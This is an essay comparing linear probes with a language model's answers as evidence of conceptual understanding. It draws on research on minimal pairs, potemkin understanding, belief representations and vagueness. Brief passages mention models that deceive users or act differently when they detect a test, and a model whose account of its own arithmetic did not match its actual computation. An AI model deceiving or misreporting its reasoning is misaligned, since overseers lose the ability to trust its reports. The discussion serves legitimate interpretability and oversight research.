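Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. A tired person who says "the cats annoys Tim" still knows English grammar. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. It treats a model's answers and output probabilities as performance, and argues that probes come closer to measuring competence. On that view, if a probe and an answer disagree about how to categorize a bandaid, the answer is more likely to be wrong.

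The experiment covered the base and chat versions of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The test items were minimal pairs, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. Some pairs tested form, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Others tested meaning, such as "Helmet can absorb shocks" and "Cap can absorb shocks".

The researchers measured each model in three ways. They asked it which sentence was better English, or which of the two things could absorb shocks, and compared the probabilities it gave the permitted answers. Without asking a question, they also checked whether it gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Finally, they trained a linear probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences using the hidden state at each sentence's last token.

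Probes scored highest, followed by sentence probability and then prompting. On syntax, the probes averaged 97 percent and prompting 56.1 percent, even though these probes used the last layer, from which the model also answers. All three methods scored lower on meaning than on form. In Llama 2, the probe was also less accurate when the wrong noun was related to the right one than when the two were unrelated. A probe may therefore be least reliable on borderline items, which usually resemble the category's members.

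The best evidence for the competence view comes from comparing base models with their chat versions. The chat versions answered questions about grammar better, but the probes' scores hardly changed, so the base models' wrong answers probably came from difficulty with the task, not from missing information about grammar. Chat training did not similarly improve answers to questions about meaning, which are closer to questions about categories.

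The gap of 41 points on syntax probably exaggerates the difference. In each round of testing, the probes had labels for four fifths of the sentences, while the prompts included no examples. The models also had to answer "1" or "2", and a bias toward either number would pull their accuracy toward 50 percent, as a threshold offset does. Nor is the 97 percent a plain accuracy. It is an F1 score that the researchers corrected as follows:

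corrected score = F × (2 − 2R)

F is the probe's F1 on the hidden states, and R is its F1 when each sentence gets a random vector instead. An R of 0.5 leaves F unchanged, but an R of 0.45 raises an F of 0.90 to 0.99.

The correction detects probes that memorize repeated sentences, but not those that use other shortcuts. On sentences with ellipsis, where the speaker leaves out words, the probe could do the task from the input vectors, before any layer had combined information from different words. Since the probe used only the last token, it must have sorted those sentences by how they ended, which takes little if any grammatical competence.

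He and colleagues suggest that probing could serve as a ground truth for competence. But competence is supposed to explain what a person says when conditions are good, and He and colleagues did not alter any hidden states to see whether the models used what the probes detected. One way to find out is to give the model clearer wording, a few examples or time to reason. If any of these brought its answers about bandaids into line with the probe, the earlier answers would look like faulty performance. If none did, the probe may have detected a distinction that the model doesn't use to classify things.

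*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) ties conceptual understanding to directions in the hidden states that connect diverse manifestations of one thing or property. A clothing direction would presumably have to respond to shirts, saris and a description of someone getting dressed. A probe that only separates garments from vegetables does not meet this higher standard for internal evidence.

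### Understanding in use

A distinction in the hidden states that never affects what a model does doesn't show that the model understands it, just as tree rings carry information about past rainfall without the tree understanding the weather. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from the philosopher Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Two of the three properties that probes could recover from the small bracket-sequence models would fail the second criterion.

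If we judge a model's understanding of a concept by how the model uses it, we still have to decide which uses should count. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam is enough to show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it incorrectly and write every haiku with the same mistake, so almost any question will expose the error.

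To make this precise, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f\* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets the whole keystone right must therefore understand the concept. The inference fails for a model whose interpretation lies outside F, because that interpretation can match f\* on every question in S and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft" when completing a poem. When asked separately, it correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme.

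To measure how common this is, the study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychological biases, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Published rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 27.5% |
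| Generating an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classification is twice the error rate, so that guessing between "yes" and "no" scores 1. The models made the fewest errors on classification, but the doubling makes it look like their worst task in the published figures.

The online critique *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that the study has no human baseline. Students, too, can memorize a definition without being able to apply it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) goes further, accepting that someone could get perfect exam scores and still lack understanding. If so, a definition was never a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correct classifications to the keystone, but this only modestly raised the share of models that got the next ten questions right. That test is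 strict, since a model with 95 percent accuracy would get ten independent questions right only 60 percent of the time.

Some of the supposed errors may also be borderline cases. For the psychological biases, behavioral scientists labeled 40 responses from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Competent judges could disagree about whether a given response shows a bias.

In a separate test that needed no outside labels, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. All of these models are now old, and the difference suggests that this kind of inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models.

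A model's own answers can therefore conflict with each other, regardless of what a probe shows. A model might define clothing as anything worn on the body, deny that a bandaid is clothing, and then include a bandaid in a list of what someone was wearing. A probe that classifies a bandaid as clothing would contradict the denial but could match the definition and the list. Disagreement between verbal tasks also limits how well any probe can match them. If a model's classifications and lists conflict on 20 percent of borderline items, a probe can match only one of them on each of those items, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90 percent.

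### What a wrong answer leaves open

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a wrong answer does not necessarily show a lack of understanding. They call language models polyphonic because many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, contribute to each output. A reliable mechanism may be present but inactive, or active but misapplied. Less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may have too little computation to use it. In one experiment they cite, models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

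They interpret GPT-4o's failed rhyme the same way. The model could explain the rhyme scheme and detect the error, so it had some of the relevant knowledge. Its behavior alone does not show whether the mechanism for applying that knowledge was missing, inactive or outweighed.

By their own standard, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". This is internal structure that tracks the relevant parts of the subject, is active, is applied correctly and controls the output. A successful probe is at most evidence that the model has structure that tracks the subject, while the model's answer depends on all four conditions.

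The standard also rules out some correct answers. A version of GPT-2 that classified film reviews accurately relied partly on actors' names, and its classification often changed when researchers swapped the names. A model's explanation of its answer can be just as misleading. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the sum at about 92 and another determined that it ended in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Likewise, a model's explanation of why a bandaid isn't clothing may have nothing to do with how it reached that answer.

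This standard is hard to apply to borderline items because "sound" means reliable by some measure of correctness. A researcher could show that a mechanism is sound for shirts and cucumbers, but that would not show that it classifies bandaids correctly.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for treating something in a model's hidden states as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over to models. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts under rules that make honesty most profitable, but there is no reason to think a model cares about money. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered models' behavior too limited to reveal beliefs, though that reason has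 weakened since 2024 as models have taken on longer and more varied tasks.

The conditions concern whether a model represents sentences as true, so they would apply here to a truth probe run on the sentence "A bandaid is clothing".

**Accuracy** requires the probe to be right about settled claims that the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. A researcher can test this on clear cases such as shirts and cucumbers, but not on a borderline case such as a bandaid. Several properties also separate shirts from cucumbers equally well, including "is clothing", "is sold in clothes shops" and "belongs in a wardrobe", and a bandaid may have some of these properties but not others. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on common facts were only 40 to 60 percent accurate when the test included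 negated sentences. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

**Coherence** means that the probe gives compatible probabilities to related sentences. If it gives "A bandaid is clothing" a probability of 0.55 and "A bandaid is not clothing" 0.65, at least one is too high, because they add up to more than 1. "A bandaid and a shirt are both clothing" also should not get a higher probability than "A bandaid is clothing". These checks don't need a correct answer for bandaids, so coherence is especially useful for borderline items. But it is a weak condition by itself, because a probe that detected whether clothes shops sell an item could also be perfectly coherent.

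**Uniformity** requires the same way of reading the hidden states to work across subjects. A probe trained only on clothing fails because it can't be used to determine whether a bookend is furniture. A truth probe could meet the condition, but the probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained scored much lower on word definitions when trained on statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly practical, because if a model tracked truth differently in each subject, researchers would have trouble finding its beliefs about new subjects.

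**Use** requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. It would be evidence of use if the model recommended a newspaper instead after researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. Similarly, a researcher could ask a model to sort a suitcase into clothes and toiletries, then push its representation of "A bandaid is clothing" toward truth. If the bandaids moved to the clothes and the toothpaste stayed with the toiletries, the representation would be affecting more than the model's yes-or-no answers. But the right change in behavior is often hard to predict, because it depends on the model's aims as well as its beliefs.

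Both the probe and the answers can fail these conditions. If neither is coherent about bandaids, the best conclusion may be that the model has no settled classification for them. It could still understand clothing, just as the students who reversed their own judgments about bookends presumably understood furniture.

Queloz and Beckmann's account gives a reason not to read uniformity too strictly. If several mechanisms can do the same job, a model might have a stable view of bandaids without storing it in one place. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for this, since better methods might decode a scattered representation consistently.

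### Borderline cases and the missing answer key

On the epistemic view of vagueness, there is a fact about whether bandaids are clothing for the probe or the answer to get right. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, holds that a vague statement is true or false even in a borderline case, but that we cannot know which. "Clothing" would then have an exact boundary, with bandaids on one side of it. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argues that defenders of this view must give reasons to believe in such boundaries and explain why nobody can find them.

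If the epistemic view is right, exactly one side is wrong in every disagreement between a probe and a yes-or-no answer, but no one could work out which. Researchers should therefore leave borderline items out of any accuracy score. They could still penalize high confidence in either direction, because a judge who cannot know the answer should give a score near the middle.

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, developed the alternative, supervaluationism, on which a vague word has many admissible precise boundaries. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible cutoffs for "tall" run from 175 to 185 cm. A man of 190 cm is tall and a man of 170 cm is not, but for a man of 180 cm, "He is tall" is neither true nor false. A probe and the model's answer can therefore disagree about him without either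 being wrong about a fact.

Some combinations of verdicts are wrong even though each verdict might be acceptable alone. A judge who calls a man of 180 cm tall and a man of 182 cm not tall is mistaken, because any cutoff that makes the first man tall also makes the second man tall. Researchers could therefore score combinations of verdicts instead of single items. If every reasonable boundary for clothing that includes bandaids also includes arm slings, a model that accepts bandaids and rejects slings has made an error.

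Supervaluationism also changes the coherence test. Low probabilities for both a statement and its denial could be reasonable if neither is true. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65 would still be too high, because they add up to more than 1.

This kind of scoring requires a list of admissible boundaries. Kenneweg and colleagues note that supervaluationism does not specify where the boundaries lie or how speakers apply a word in context. Human votes could help, but a researcher would have to decide how much support a boundary needs to be admissible. Fine later proposed a different approach, in which vagueness concerns a range of cases rather than a single case. This is also a reason to test a series of items rather than a bandaid alone.

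A chapter version of *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* takes a middle position. It defines a borderline case as one where two people can disagree without either being at fault, but it does not conclude that a statement about such a case lacks a truth value. On this definition, a scorer should accept either "yes" or "no" for a bandaid, but only "yes" for a shirt.

All of these schemes are awkward to combine with a forced choice. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr (2003) asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". People are reluctant to say yes or no, and Dorr argues that this differs from their reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. More facts could settle whether such life exists, but someone who knew everything relevant about the glass would still hesitate.

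A model might hesitate because it lacks information about an unfamiliar garment, or it might have all the relevant information about bandaids and still find neither "yes" nor "no" suitable. Neither an answer margin near zero nor a probe score near 0.5 distinguishes these cases. A researcher could add a third option, such as "it depends on where you draw the line", and then supply more facts about the item. If the facts move the model to "yes" or "no", its hesitation probably came from ignorance. If the model keeps choosing the third option for bandaids but not for shirts, it is treating bandaids as a borderline case. A two-way probe that classifies bandaids as clothing would then disagree with the model only because the probe had no third option.

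### Why researchers choose a probe over a question

Researchers often choose a probe for practical reasons unrelated to theories of understanding, such as cost. A company that wants to screen every conversation for misuse can have a second language model read each one, or it can apply a probe to hidden states that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports better performance than prompted language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Cost is a good reason to use a probe only if the company has suitable labels and new conversations resemble the ones used for training. It matters little in a study of a few hundred borderline items, where asking the model is already cheap.

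Researchers may also distrust the model's answers. A model that is deceiving its users, or behaving differently because it has detected a test, may not answer honestly when asked about it. Using a probe instead assumes that whatever distorts the answers leaves the relevant hidden states intact. It also requires training examples in which researchers know what the model was doing. There is no obvious reason for a model to misreport how it classifies bandaids, so this argument for probes applies better to categories such as harmful requests, where the model's refusal policy can affect its answer.

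Another reason is that some boundaries are easier to illustrate than to describe. A researcher may have hundreds of labeled examples but be unable to write a prompt that conveys exactly which texts belong in the category. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to training by using probes to measure open-ended behavior, such as making false statements, and rewarding a model according to the results. The labels determine the boundary, which is an advantage for a practical classifier but a drawback for a study of the model's own category.

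The last common reason for disagreement is calibration. Liu and colleagues found that much of their probes' advantage over answers came from better-calibrated probabilities. But if the model already ranks the items well, a single correction to the answer margins may be enough to fix the calibration. Calibration also has to be checked against an outcome, and the only one available for a bandaid is how people vote. A probe that predicts those votes well may still not show where the model draws its own boundary.
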